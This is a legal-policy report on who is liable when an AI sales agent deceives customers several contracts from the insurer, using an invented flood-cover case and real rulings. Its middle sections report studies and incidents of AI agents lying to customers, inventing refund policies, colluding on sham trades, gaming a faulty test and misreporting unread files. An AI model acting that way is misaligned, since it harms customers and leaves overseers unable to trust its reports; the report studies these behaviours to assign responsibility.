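# Who is responsible when an AI agent deceives someone several contracts away from the company it works for

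## The parties in the chain and the questions to be answered

Many companies reach their customers through other companies. An insurer may pay an agency to sell its policies, the agency may pay a telemarketing firm to find buyers, and that firm may pass the work on again. The seller at the end of the chain may now be an AI agent, which is software built on an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions, such as handling sales calls. If the agent deceives a customer, the company whose product it was selling may be several contracts away and may never have heard of the firm that ran the software. Nearly all the law on which company is responsible for the deception was developed for human sellers. It includes the law of agency (the rules on when one person's acts bind another), fraud, consumer protection and product liability.

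### The insurer's chain

This report uses one invented case throughout. An insurer hires a sales agency, which hires a telemarketing firm. The telemarketing firm passes the calls to a call centre without telling the agency or the insurer. The call centre uses an AI voice agent licensed from a reseller, which built it on a developer's model. The AI agent falsely tells customers that the insurer's policy covers flood damage, and they lose $5 million in total.

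| Party | What it does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Issues the policy and collects the premiums | Principal: the company at the top, on whose behalf the others ultimately work |
| Sales agency | Sells the policy under a contract with the insurer | Intermediary |
| Telemarketing firm | Takes on the calls, then hands them over in secret | Intermediary |
| Call centre | Runs the AI voice agent that speaks to customers | Deployer: the company that puts the AI agent to work under its own authority |
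| Reseller | Packages the model as a voice product and licenses it out | Reseller |
| Developer | Trained the model | Developer |

Five contracts link the insurer to the developer. Three are for services and run from the insurer down to the call centre. The other two are for software and run from the developer through the reseller to the call centre. Only the call centre deals with both sides.

The deployer is therefore the call centre, not the insurer, although a customer who heard the insurer's name on the phone would probably assume otherwise. The EU's AI Act defines "deployer" in much the same way. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's table of the Act's terms describes a deployer as a person or body "using an AI system under its authority". The reseller is harder to classify. If it sells the voice product under its own name, it looks like a provider. If it only passes on another firm's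 product, it is closer to a distributor, which the Act's *Article 3* describes as a member of the supply chain other than the provider or importer.

Not everyone uses these words the same way. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) use "deployer" for a firm that adapts a model for a particular use (here, the reseller) and "user" for the firm that puts the result to work. They chose these terms deliberately and warn that the AI Act's usage differs.

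Their account of who knows what still applies to the insurer's case. A developer knows its model's limits and common failures but not what others will do with it. The firm that runs the system knows how it is used, but may not know about failures that people earlier in the chain have already found. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of a statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce on English law, reports the same conclusion, that no one in an AI supply chain can see all of it. Both works are about the supply of software. The insurer's case also involves a gap in knowledge about the supply of services, because the insurer and its agency do not know that the call centre exists.

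Courts have already heard cases involving chains like this, with human callers. According to *Hossfeld v Allstate Insurance Company* (2024), a US district court's opinion, two owners of Allstate agencies in Texas hired Transfer Kings, which subcontracted to Atlantic Telemarketing. Atlantic made twelve sales calls to a man whose number Allstate had put on its own do-not-call list months earlier. Santiago (2026) reports in *Appeals court rules Allstate not liable for subcontractor's telemarketing calls* that neither Allstate nor its agents knew about the subcontractor until after the man had sued.

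Voice software is also used in insurance. *A health insurance agency's journey from pilot to full-time voice AI agent* (Vartabedian, 2026) describes how the agency eHealth turned to it after struggling with call volume, especially during the yearly enrolment period for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people.

Two lawsuits from November 2026 allege that AI software made sales calls within a chain of companies. *Allstate Sued Over AI-Voice Insurance Sales Calls* (Levine, 2026) summarises them. In the Washington case, a man says that an artificial voice rang him in November 2022, gave its name as "Lisa with Consumer Insurance Association" and offered to save him money on car insurance. An Allstate agency then called him about a quote, and later named the lead vendor it used, a firm that finds likely buyers and sells their details. The vendor's lawyer agreed that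 the vendor had called the man but denied that the voice was artificial. Both suits are about calling people without their consent, not about false claims of cover, and neither court had ruled by late November. The dispute over the voice matters for the insurer's case because the companies higher up the chain may be unable to tell whether an AI agent made a given call.

### AI agents and legal agents

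In law, an agent is a person or company that acts on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), from a summary of US agency law on which courts often draw, describes this as a relationship between one "person" and another to which both consent. The relationship matters to outsiders because the agent has "power to affect the principal's legal relations" (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). A legal agent who signs a contract within its authority binds the principal to it.

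Software engineers use the word "agent" differently. Reed and colleagues call an AI system agentic when its user sets a goal and the system works out how to reach it, can call on tools and other AI systems, and acts directly on the outside world. In the example, the call centre sets the goal of selling policies, and the software chooses what to say. The insurance trade adds to the confusion by calling its human sellers agents, as Allstate does.

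Could the voice software be a legal agent as well? *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper under anonymous review for a machine-learning conference in 2026, argues that it could not, because software cannot form an agreement, hold property or forfeit a licence. Software also takes instructions from several parties at once (those who train the model, host it, build products on it and use it), whereas a legal agent is supposed to be loyal to one principal unless everyone concerned agrees otherwise. On this view the legal agent, if there is one, is the company that deploys the system. The US law firm Frankfurt Kurnit also expects courts to refuse AI agents independent legal standing, and points out that they cannot pay damages or appear in court. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that some person or company must bear the duties of loyalty and care that a human agent would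 owe the principal, because an AI agent cannot owe any duties.

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reviews two proposals from scholars to change this. One would make AI agents "legal actors", which have duties of their own without being legal persons. The other would grant them a limited personhood so that they could make contracts and take responsibility for their actions. Neither would by itself help the flood customers, who need someone able to pay $5 million.

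So the voice agent in the example is an AI agent, not a legal agent. The call centre could be a legal agent of the insurer, perhaps as a subagent (one that another legal agent appoints with the principal's permission), depending on what the companies said to one another and how they acted. Calling the call centre's software an "agent" doesn't affect this.

### Chains of companies and chains of AI agents

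Writers on AI also describe chains of AI agents that hand tasks to each other. In the usual design, as Srinivasan describes it in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, a coordinating agent receives a request, splits it into parts and passes each part to a specialised agent, often one that a different company built. The coordinator makes these choices while the task is running. No human picks the combination, and the company that deployed the coordinator may not know which other systems took part. An agent can also create new agents for part of a job, and these often cease to exist when the job ends. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that this can currently happen without a record of the legal authority under which each new agent acts.

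The insurer's chain is slower than a chain of AI agents and leaves more written records. People at each firm chose the next firm and made a contract with it, even in the secret handover to the call centre. The insurer doesn't know about that handover because the telemarketing firm didn't disclose it, but a court could in principle get the contract from either firm. When AI agents pick each other in the middle of a call, there may be no such document to find.

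A real chain could have both features. For instance, the call centre's voice agent might pass a customer to another supplier's AI agent to take the payment. The example leaves this out so that a single AI agent makes every statement in dispute.

### What counts as deception

From here on, deception means leading a customer to a false belief that matters to their decision, through a false statement, a misleading omission or concealment. Honest mistakes don't count. If the policy excludes floods and the voice agent says "This policy covers floods", that is a false statement. If a customer asks about water damage and the voice agent mentions only burst pipes and leaking roofs, every word may be true, but the omission is still misleading. If the customer asks to see the exclusions and the voice agent changes the subject, that is concealment.

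The first half of this definition is close to the one that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer-protection regulator, has used since 1983. As the FTC (2016) restated it, a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do. Examples in the FTC's original policy statement include false oral statements and certain failures to disclose.

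Deception is harder to distinguish from an honest mistake when the seller is software. With a human seller, one would ask what the seller knew. Researchers disagree about whether it makes sense to say that software knows or intends anything, and many define deception by behaviour instead. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey by a large international team, counts a signal as deceptive if it leads the receiver to a mistaken belief, and then to an action that benefits the system that sent it. The survey treats hallucination, where a model produces nonsense or departs from its source material without benefiting, as a different problem. This definition is awkward to apply to a sales call, because the commission goes to the companies and the software benefits only in the limited sense that a sale meets its goal.

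*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) gives a test that is easier to apply. An algorithm deceives if it causes someone to accept a false proposition while the algorithm itself "does not operate as though" the proposition were true. If the voice agent assures a customer that the policy covers floods but enters "flood excluded" on the application form during the same call, its actions contradict its words, and we can tell without looking inside the model. If the call centre had instead loaded an outdated brochure, the voice agent would both promise flood cover and enter it on the form, so its error would be closer to an honest mistake than to deception.

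Many real calls will fall between those two. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that a model may repeat a common misconception simply because its training made the false wording likely. That is different from a tendency to choose false statements because they mislead. A transcript of one call may not show which caused the false statement, and the customer without flood cover is equally badly off either way. The definition leaves open whether software can intend anything. It also does not settle how to prove a person's or company's intent, which some legal claims require.

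### Three questions about responsibility

Someone who asks which company is responsible for the flood calls may have any of these questions in mind:

- Who must compensate the customers?
- Whom may a regulator punish?
- Who bears the loss once the companies have settled with each other?

People often treat these questions as one, but the answers can be different companies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* found in October 2026 that no legal regime yet divides responsibility among all the parties to an AI chain, so nobody can look up the answers in one place.

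Compensation and punishment overlap in practice, because a regulator's case can lead to payments to customers. Benefytt Technologies sold health-related products, often through a network of telemarketing companies and lead generators. The FTC (2022) accused it of selling sham insurance, and the company had to pay $100 million, which went towards refunds. But a refund returns what the customer paid for the plan. Georgetown CHIR's *The Feds Crack Down on Sham Insurance*, a commentary from a health-insurance research centre, observed that it does not cover the medical bills the plan failed to pay. Refunds in the insurer's case would likewise return the premiums but not pay for the flood repairs.

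Private lawsuits can also be punitive. Under the US robocall law at issue in the Allstate suits, damages are $500 a call, and Levine notes that a court can raise them to $1,500 if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly.

Contracts mostly determine who bears the final loss. According to Enyo Law, English law is likely to keep treating them as the main way to divide liability among the firms in an AI supply chain. One firm may give another an indemnity, which is a promise to cover the other's loss, and the contract may cap the amount. These terms bind the firms that agreed to them but, as Frankfurt Kurnit stresses, not consumers or regulators. For example, an insurer that tells a flooded customer to take it up with the contractor is relying on an arrangement the customer never agreed to.

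The answers to these questions can differ widely, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that a court orders the insurer to pay the customers their $5 million, and a regulator fines the call centre $1 million. The sales agency has agreed to indemnify the insurer for up to $3 million, and it pays that sum. It then tries to recover the money from the telemarketing firm, which arranged the secret handover, but the firm has closed and has no assets. Of the $5 million, the agency finally bears $3 million and the insurer $2 million, while the telemarketing firm pays nothing.

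## How an AI agent comes to deceive, and which layer causes it

The voice agent's false statement about flood cover could have come from a sales target, an instruction to lie, a wrong brochure, the model's training or a message from another AI agent. The call centre controls some of these causes and other companies in the chain control the rest, so the cause determines who could have prevented the customers' loss. Most of the evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers give AI models a role and count how often the models deceive someone.

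### A sales target that rewards deception

Suppose the call centre tells the voice agent to sell as many policies as it can and says nothing about honesty. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied a similar incentive in a simulated online market. All the sellers and buyers were AI agents running on GPT-4o, a now outdated OpenAI model. The platform fixed the prices, and each seller privately decided whether to make a good or a poor product and how to advertise it. An honest seller earned $4 on a good product and $1 on a poor one. A seller that passed off a poor product as good earned $6, and the buyer lost $4.

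In the basic market, only buyers' ratings discouraged cheating. In another version, sellers could also offer a warranty by depositing $8 on a product they advertised as good. A buyer who received a poor one could pay $1 to challenge the sale, and the seller then lost the deposit, for a net loss of $2. If buyers challenge a share p of such sales, cheating earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, compared with $4 for honesty, so cheating under warranty is more profitable than honesty only if buyers challenge fewer than one sale in four.

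The researchers ran each version five times. With ratings alone, sellers misdescribed the product in an average of 45.8 out of 357 sales (13%), although the number varied widely between runs. With warranties, the average fell to 14.0 out of about 462 (3%), buyers did better, and there were more honest sales. When the researchers asked sellers in the ratings-only market about their plans, every one intended to exploit the final rounds, when bad ratings could no longer hurt them.

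Lei and colleagues then sent the sellers messages about rising platform fees, a debt crisis or a price war. With warranties, misdescribed sales averaged zero under fee pressure and 1.0 under debt. In the price war they averaged 8.0, not much below the 9.8 with ratings alone. The ratings-only market had far fewer misdescribed sales under every kind of pressure than it had without any. That difference can't be attributed to pressure alone, because sellers could talk to each other in the pressure runs but not in the original ones.

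Ratings would do little to protect the insurer's customers, who would learn of the exclusion only after a flood. The closest equivalent to a warranty would be a rule that a seller loses its commission if it misdescribed the policy. The insurer, the agency and the telemarketing firm each pay the next company down for sales, so any of them could have imposed this rule on the company it pays.

Insurance buyers, like people paying for a car repair or a medical treatment, also can't easily judge what they are getting. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated services of this kind with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Four AI sellers competed for four AI buyers, each with a big or small problem that only the seller could diagnose. An expensive treatment solved both problems, while a cheap one solved only the small one. Sellers could cheat by giving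 the cheap treatment for a big problem, giving the expensive one for a small problem, or charging for the expensive one after giving the cheap one.

The researchers changed the one line of the sellers' instructions that stated their goal. The table compares the results over 16 rounds, in markets where buyers could not recognise individual sellers, with those from an earlier experiment with people.

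| Seller and goal | Cheap treatment for a big problem | Overcharging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, no stated goal | 99.8% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.1, own profit | 100% | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness to the buyer | 1.7% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.1, combined gain of seller and buyer | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| Human sellers | 73% | 79% |

Letting buyers recognise sellers helped only slightly. Sellers with no stated goal still gave the cheap treatment for 86.7% of big problems. Buyers mostly looked at the price and kept returning to sellers who cheated them. In separate one-round markets, a rule requiring sellers to solve the problem stopped them from undertreating big problems, but sellers without a goal of fairness or shared gain kept overcharging.

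In the insurer's case, the call centre would write the line that states the goal, so it could most easily have prevented the deception. The near-total fraud by sellers with no stated goal is harder to interpret. Their instructions were to find a strategy, and included a reminder that they had no legal duty to solve the problem, which may have encouraged cheating. The sellers also chose treatments and prices in a game and never had to tell a customer anything false.

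In a simulation with more realistic conversations, AI agents misstated product defects, made up company policies and coordinated prices. Nair (2026), in *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?*, attributes these findings to a May 2026 study from New York University. They probably come from a working paper by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, because Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) had already reported matching findings from their work in April.

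Soltes and Jung worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety company, and had 20 models run a simulated vending-machine business for a year. They told the models to maximise profit, but neither told them to cut corners nor forbade it. Some agents refused refunds by calling defects normal variation or by inventing a policy against returns. The agents also had to pay for the computing they used, and their reasoning logs show that they went from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them, often without review. The Harvard Gazette's account gives no rates, so it shows that a profit goal can lead to this behaviour but not how often it does. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that a later model, Claude Opus 5, set a record in a vending simulation while fabricating supplier bids and ignoring refunds.

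### An instruction to deceive

The call centre might instead order the voice agent to promise flood cover. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares the effects of a business goal and a direct order. It introduces KnownLieBench, a test in which 18 models act as customer-service agents in eight fields, including health-insurance claims. Before each conversation, the researchers ask the model a neutral question about what the company owes the customer. They score the conversation only if the model answers correctly, so that they don't mistake ignorance for lying.

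When the models had a private business goal that conflicted with the customer's rights, they lied in about 24–25% of conversations on average. When the researchers ordered them to deny the claim and give a false explanation, they lied in about 69%. The increase varied widely by model. With the most suspicious customers, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 9% to 88% and Claude Sonnet 5 from under 2% to 36%, while GPT-5.5 did not lie in either condition. The order came with a deceptive role and worked examples, which may account for some of the increase.

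The call centre could have prevented this by not giving the order. But GPT-5.5's result suggests that a developer can train a model to refuse, and a reseller could choose such a model or design its product to reject the order.

Managers may not need to give a clear order for an AI agent to deceive someone. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports that people were more likely to cheat when a machine could do it for them, especially if they could set a high-level goal without spelling out anything dishonest. The research covered 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*. A call-centre manager could likewise ask for "maximum sales" and get false promises of flood cover without writing one down. This does not settle whether the law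 would treat those promises as the company's intent.

Köbis and colleagues also found that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Prohibitions specific to the task reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it. A prohibition can backfire if it mentions the penalty. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested twelve models as purchasing chatbots with environmental rules to follow, and found that they could treat a stated penalty as a cost to weigh against the gain from breaking the rule. On that evidence, "never promise flood cover" may be a safer instruction than one that adds the size of the fine.

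### False or missing product information

If the call centre loaded a brochure that leaves out the flood exclusion, the voice agent may have repeated an error that began elsewhere. The insurer wrote the policy, and its sales material then passed through the agency and the telemarketing firm. The company that first dropped the exclusion could have prevented the false statements by keeping it in, and any later company could have prevented them by checking the brochure against the policy. The secret handover makes corrections harder, because the insurer doesn't know that the call centre needs a new brochure.

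AI agents often fail to catch such errors themselves. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in simulated versions of business systems such as Salesforce and Slack. Misleading Slack messages caused 16 of the models to report the wrong status for a support ticket, in 47 of 57 runs. Across all 41 tasks, 40% of the runs that produced an answer contained a violation, most commonly a false claim about actions or records. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke violations, so that percentage doesn't describe ordinary office work.

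The agent may also have the correct document but not read it. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or failed to mention the gap. If the voice agent had the page of exclusions and never opened it, the fault would lie with the model or with the way the reseller or call centre set it up, not with the companies that supplied the page.

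### A flaw from the model's training

KnownLieBench gave every model the same cases, tools and instructions, so the large gaps in how often they lied point to how their developers built them. When given only the business goal, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 52–54% of conversations and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B in 47–50%. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 lied in almost none or none.

The researchers also retrained a few models. Training for honesty significantly reduced lying. Training that favoured the company's interests did not significantly increase it, which is mildly reassuring if a reseller tunes its voice agent on profitable calls. Training on conversations graded for deception left the frequency of lies under the business goal about the same, but the lies these models told without that goal became more successful. These were small experiments on models with downloadable weights,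 and a large commercial training run might have different effects.

A false statement can have more than one cause. If the KnownLieBench results carried over to sales calls, the same target would produce many lies from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and almost none from GPT-5.5. Changing either the target or the model would then have protected the flood customers. The call centre chose the target, but the reseller chose the model, and the call centre may not know which model its voice product uses.

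### A false message from another AI agent

The insurer's chain contains only one AI agent. Suppose the voice agent also checked each customer's cover with another supplier's quotation agent, which wrongly replied that the policy covers floods. That supplier could have prevented the wrong reply, and the call centre could have caught it by requiring the voice agent to compare it with the policy.

It can be hard to tell whether such a message was deceptive. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examines emails between AI agents in simulated commerce. The researchers checked the reasoning each agent produced before sending an email for knowing misrepresentation that the text did not reveal. They also found that records can make honest statements look false. An agent's cash balance changes during the day, so a true statement about it may not match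 the single figure in the log. A quotation agent's answer could be out of date in the same way.

A dishonest deal also requires another agent to accept it. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated coffee trade, an agent running on GPT-6 Astra had a revenue target of $20,000. It proposed to a rival that they sell each other equal lots of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 33 times the highest price consumers would pay, so that both could report revenue. When the rival also ran on GPT-6 Astra, the trades went ahead. Kimi K3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted in most runs, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 always refused, even when it had the same target.

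AI agents can also copy each other's misconduct. Newsroom America's *When AI agents learn to cheat from their colleagues* (2026) reports on programming experiments by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School. The agents had instructions not to get around a defective automated test. In one experiment, 94% of agents that saw that the grading system had accepted a colleague's shortcut broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. In another, a reviewing AI rejected almost every improper solution, but 59 of 172 agents still broke the rules. Models also differed in these experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the test as faulty in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut.

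A call centre may run hundreds of copies of a voice agent. If the copies share records of successful calls, a false promise that closed a sale for one copy could spread to the others. The reseller or the call centre, whichever decides what the copies share, could prevent that by keeping calls with false promises out of the records.

### Diffusion of responsibility

A team of AI agents may let a false statement through even if no agent set out to deceive. People in a group often each do less because someone else might act, which is called diffusion of responsibility. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) found a similar pattern among AI agents working on software and consulting tasks. A single agent's safety score was 24 percentage points higher than a team's. Teams tested their work less often and were less likely to fix the harm they discovered.

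The researchers then compared runs in which the agents had behaved alike. The gap fell to 18 points when they allowed for whether any agent had tested the work, to 17 when they allowed for whether one had discovered harm, and to 4 when they also allowed for whether any had tried to fix the problem. Putting one agent in charge of safety brought the team's checking back to the level of a single agent. A shared safety document helped modestly, apparently by making agents more cautious in their own part of the work. Using both measures together was the most reliable.

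For example, a reseller might sell a voice product in which one agent talks to the customer, another looks up the cover and a third reviews the call. Each might rely on the others to notice the flood exclusion. The reseller could reduce that risk by making one agent responsible for checking every statement about cover.

### From simulations to real sales

Simulations are useful for isolating causes because a researcher can change one line of an agent's instructions and keep everything else the same, which is impossible with calls that have already taken place. But simulations are much less useful for predicting how often a real voice agent will deceive. In Erlei and Meub's markets, one form of fraud ranged from under 2% to 100% depending on the stated goal, so we can't use those results to predict the rate at a call centre whose instructions we haven't seen.

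Another problem is that the customers in most of these studies are also software. Among the models that lied most on KnownLieBench, lies told under the business goal succeeded 18% of the time with suspicious customers and 58% of the time with trusting ones, but the researchers had set how each kind of customer would behave. The agents in that test also denied customers what a company already owed them, which is closer to handling claims than to selling policies. Lei and colleagues do cite an earlier experiment with human buyers, in which AI sellers advertised deceptively when only ratings restrained them and did so less when there were warranties.

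AI agents have also deceived people outside experiments. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) gathers incidents from public sources, including a coding agent that repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault and then made up data to support the claim. These incidents aren't sales calls, and a collection of them can't show how often agents deceive people. Businesses that monitor their agents closely could provide better figures. Andon Labs runs real vending machines, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes monitoring almost every customer interaction by hand. Even with a small network, the company needed other AI models to help monitor the agents' reasoning and their messages to each other.

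For the flood calls, each possible cause would leave different evidence:

| Cause | Layer that could have prevented it | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Sales target | Call centre, which set the agent's goal; the companies above it, which set the commissions | The goal in the agent's instructions; commission terms; fewer false claims in a rerun without the target |
| Instruction to deceive | Call centre; reseller, if its standard script contained the instruction or its product could have blocked it; developer, if training could have made the model refuse | The agent's full instructions, with a record of who wrote and changed them |
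| False or missing product information | The first company to drop the exclusion; any later company that had the correct policy | Each company's copy of the brochure, compared with the policy; a record of which files the agent opened |
| Flaw from training | Developer; reseller, if it retrained the model or chose a poor one | False claims that continue with correct documents and a neutral goal, and stop with a different model |
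| False message from another AI agent | Supplier of the other agent; call centre, if it required no check | Dated messages between the agents, compared with the policy on that date |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Reseller or call centre, whichever designed the team of agents | Logs in which no agent checked the claim, or one noticed the error and left it |

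## Whose statement it is and whose intent counts

The flood customers must first show that the voice agent's words legally count as some company's statement. If they allege fraud, they must also show that someone was dishonest, and courts have so far looked for dishonesty in people, not in software.

### Whose words they are

A Canadian tribunal and a German court have each held a company responsible for false statements by its own AI system. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt was booking flights after a grandmother's death when the airline's website chatbot said he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. This was wrong, and Air Canada refused the claim. According to Mondaq's *Moffatt v Air Canada*, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and added that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website.

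British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, rejected both defences. It called the first "a remarkable submission" and said the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", in a passage quoted by Low (2024) in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*. On the second, it saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. The decision carries limited weight. Hedley (2024), in a mailing-list message with the same title, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis.

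The German court, a regional court in Munich, gave much fuller reasons. On 28 May 2026 it ordered Google to stop making false claims about two related publishing companies (LG München I, 2026). The claims appeared in an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes in response to a search. When someone searched for one publisher's name with the German word for "scam", a combination that Google's autocomplete suggested, the overview presented the suspicion as true, listed the supposed tricks and advised readers what to do. It also connected the publishers with other firms, although none of the pages it linked to made that connection.

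The court treated the overview as Google's own statement. Google's AI had written it in its own words, with its own structure, and had added claims that its sources did not contain. Google had also chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The court rejected four defences:

- **Google only runs a search engine.** German courts don't expect a search engine to check every page it lists, because the web would be unusable without search. But people can search without AI Overviews, and Google can compare an overview with its sources.
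- **Users can check the links.** A newspaper can be liable for a false headline even if the reader could learn more inside. The overview was likewise complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable.
- **Google must act only when told of an obvious violation.** The websites had never made the false claims, so the publishers could not sue them. If Google had to correct only obvious falsehoods, the publishers might have had no remedy against the others.
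- **EU law protects companies that host other people's content.** This content was Google's own.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. Google disagrees with the theory and said it would appeal (*German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026). The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) quotes Google's position that overviews "reflect" information already on the web, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that no linked page made the connection. The order was an interim injunction, for which German law requires no fault, so the court did not have to decide what anyone at Google knew.

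Air Canada and Google each offered an AI system to the public under their own name, and neither case involved a chain of contractors. In the insurer's chain, the call centre put the voice agent on the phone, but customers heard the insurer's name. The reasoning in both cases applies most clearly to the call centre. The Munich court also emphasized control over the algorithms, so its reasoning could extend to the reseller and developer, although neither presents the voice agent to customers.

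English courts have not yet decided whether an AI system can make a statement on a company's behalf. Enyo Law reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that a company may be liable if it presents a chatbot as speaking for it, represents that the chatbot is accurate, or adopts the chatbot's statements. Someone who passes on AI output with no knowledge or belief about it probably isn't responsible for its accuracy, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. For example, the sales agency may only be passing on a call summary if it forwards it marked "written by AI, not checked", but it has probably adopted the summary if it sends the same text on its own letterhead as confirmation of cover.

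A disclaimer can help a company avoid being held to what its chatbot says. Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2* advises businesses to tell users that a chatbot runs on AI and may be inaccurate. This advice is hard to follow on a sales call, because few customers would buy a policy from a voice agent that warned them not to rely on its description of the policy.

### What each claim requires

Once the customers have identified the company that made the statement, what they must prove about its state of mind depends on the legal claim they bring. The table compares two private claims with section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, the US law behind the FTC's definition of deception.

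| Claim | What must be shown | State of mind | The flood-cover statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceit | A false statement, meant to be believed; the customer relies on it and suffers loss | Knowledge that it is false, or indifference to whether it is true | Succeeds only if the customers can find a dishonest or reckless person |
| Negligent misrepresentation | A duty of care to the customer; a false or misleading statement, made carelessly; reliance; loss | No dishonesty needed | Could succeed if the call centre never checked the voice agent's answers against the policy |
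| Section 5 of the FTC Act | A statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and is material | None | Satisfied: the policy excludes floods, and cover affects the decision to buy |

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. Lerners, a Canadian law firm, lists the five findings: Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, its chatbot's statement was untrue, the airline made the statement negligently, Moffatt relied on it, and he lost money as a result. The flood customers would find the duty of care hardest to establish, because Air Canada was dealing with its own passenger, whereas a call centre may argue that it owed its duties to the firm that hired it. The duty is also unsettled in England. Wong argues in *Chatbots duty of care* that the principles for human advisers should apply equally to machines, but acknowledges that there is no authoritative ruling yet.

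Section 5 doesn't require proof of intent, but only the FTC can enforce it, so the customers would have to rely on state consumer laws or a private claim such as negligence. They might still want to prove deceit, because courts are generally more willing to punish fraud with extra damages and to disregard contract terms that limit liability for it.

### Divided knowledge

Deceit is hard to prove against a chain of companies because the knowledge it requires may be split among them. The insurer knows that the policy excludes floods but doesn't know what the voice agent is telling people. The call centre knows the script, and may have recordings of the promise, but has never seen the full policy. As a result, nobody in the chain knows that customers are being told something false.

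The English Court of Appeal faced a small version of this problem in *Armstrong and Another v. Strain and Others* (1952). Strain used estate agents to sell his bungalow, and one of them, Skinner, told the buyers that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. They paid £2,400, and cracks soon appeared. The building had settled four times before, and according to unchallenged expert evidence it was not fit to secure a loan. Skinner did not know the facts that made his statement false, and Strain, who knew them, did not know that Skinner was making it.

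The buyers argued that a principal and agent are one person in law, so the court should combine Strain's knowledge with Skinner's words. The trial judge, Devlin, refused. He found neither man fraudulent, though he acquitted Strain "with reservations", and held that combining two innocent states of mind does not produce a dishonest one. The Court of Appeal agreed.

In the trial judgment in *Armstrong v Strain*, as quoted in a summary, Devlin distinguished a fact that someone has stored away in memory from one the person is fully conscious of. He reasoned that deceit requires the second kind of knowledge. On this view, having the flood exclusion in its files doesn't make the insurer dishonest about a call it doesn't know about.

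Even after the decision, a principal is liable if it deliberately keeps an agent ignorant, hoping that the agent will say something false. A principal can also be liable when one agent supplies a dishonest statement and another innocently repeats it. Suppose the telemarketing firm cut the flood exclusion from the brochure so that callers would promise flood cover. The firm could be liable for deceit even if everyone at the call centre believed the brochure.

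One of the appeal judges, Singleton, also suggested that courts might treat knowledge spread within a single company differently. If an officer writes something untrue while many colleagues know the truth, a court may well find that the officer had no belief in the statement or did not care whether it was true. That could matter if the call centre's compliance staff had the policy and its sales staff wrote the script. This argument is less useful against separate companies, and it still depends on what a particular human speaker believed.

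The voice agent makes deceit harder to establish. A human caller who promised flood cover while entering "flood excluded" on the application form would know about both the promise and the exclusion, and would almost certainly be dishonest. But if software did the same and no employee had compared the call with the form, there might be no person whose state of mind could support a claim of deceit.

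The buyers in *Armstrong* had no good alternative, because precedent prevented them from arguing negligence before the Court of Appeal. English law has since recognised claims for careless statements. Divided knowledge therefore harms the flood customers less than it harmed the Armstrongs, provided the customers can show that someone owed them a duty of care.

### The people behind the program

In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered whose knowledge counts when software acts without a person watching. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, trading programs had made trades at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine, which ran the exchange, cancelled the trades and argued that the contracts were void because the losing traders had made a mistake that B2C2, the winner, knew about. No one at B2C2 had known about the trades when they happened, so the court examined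 what the programmer of its software had known.

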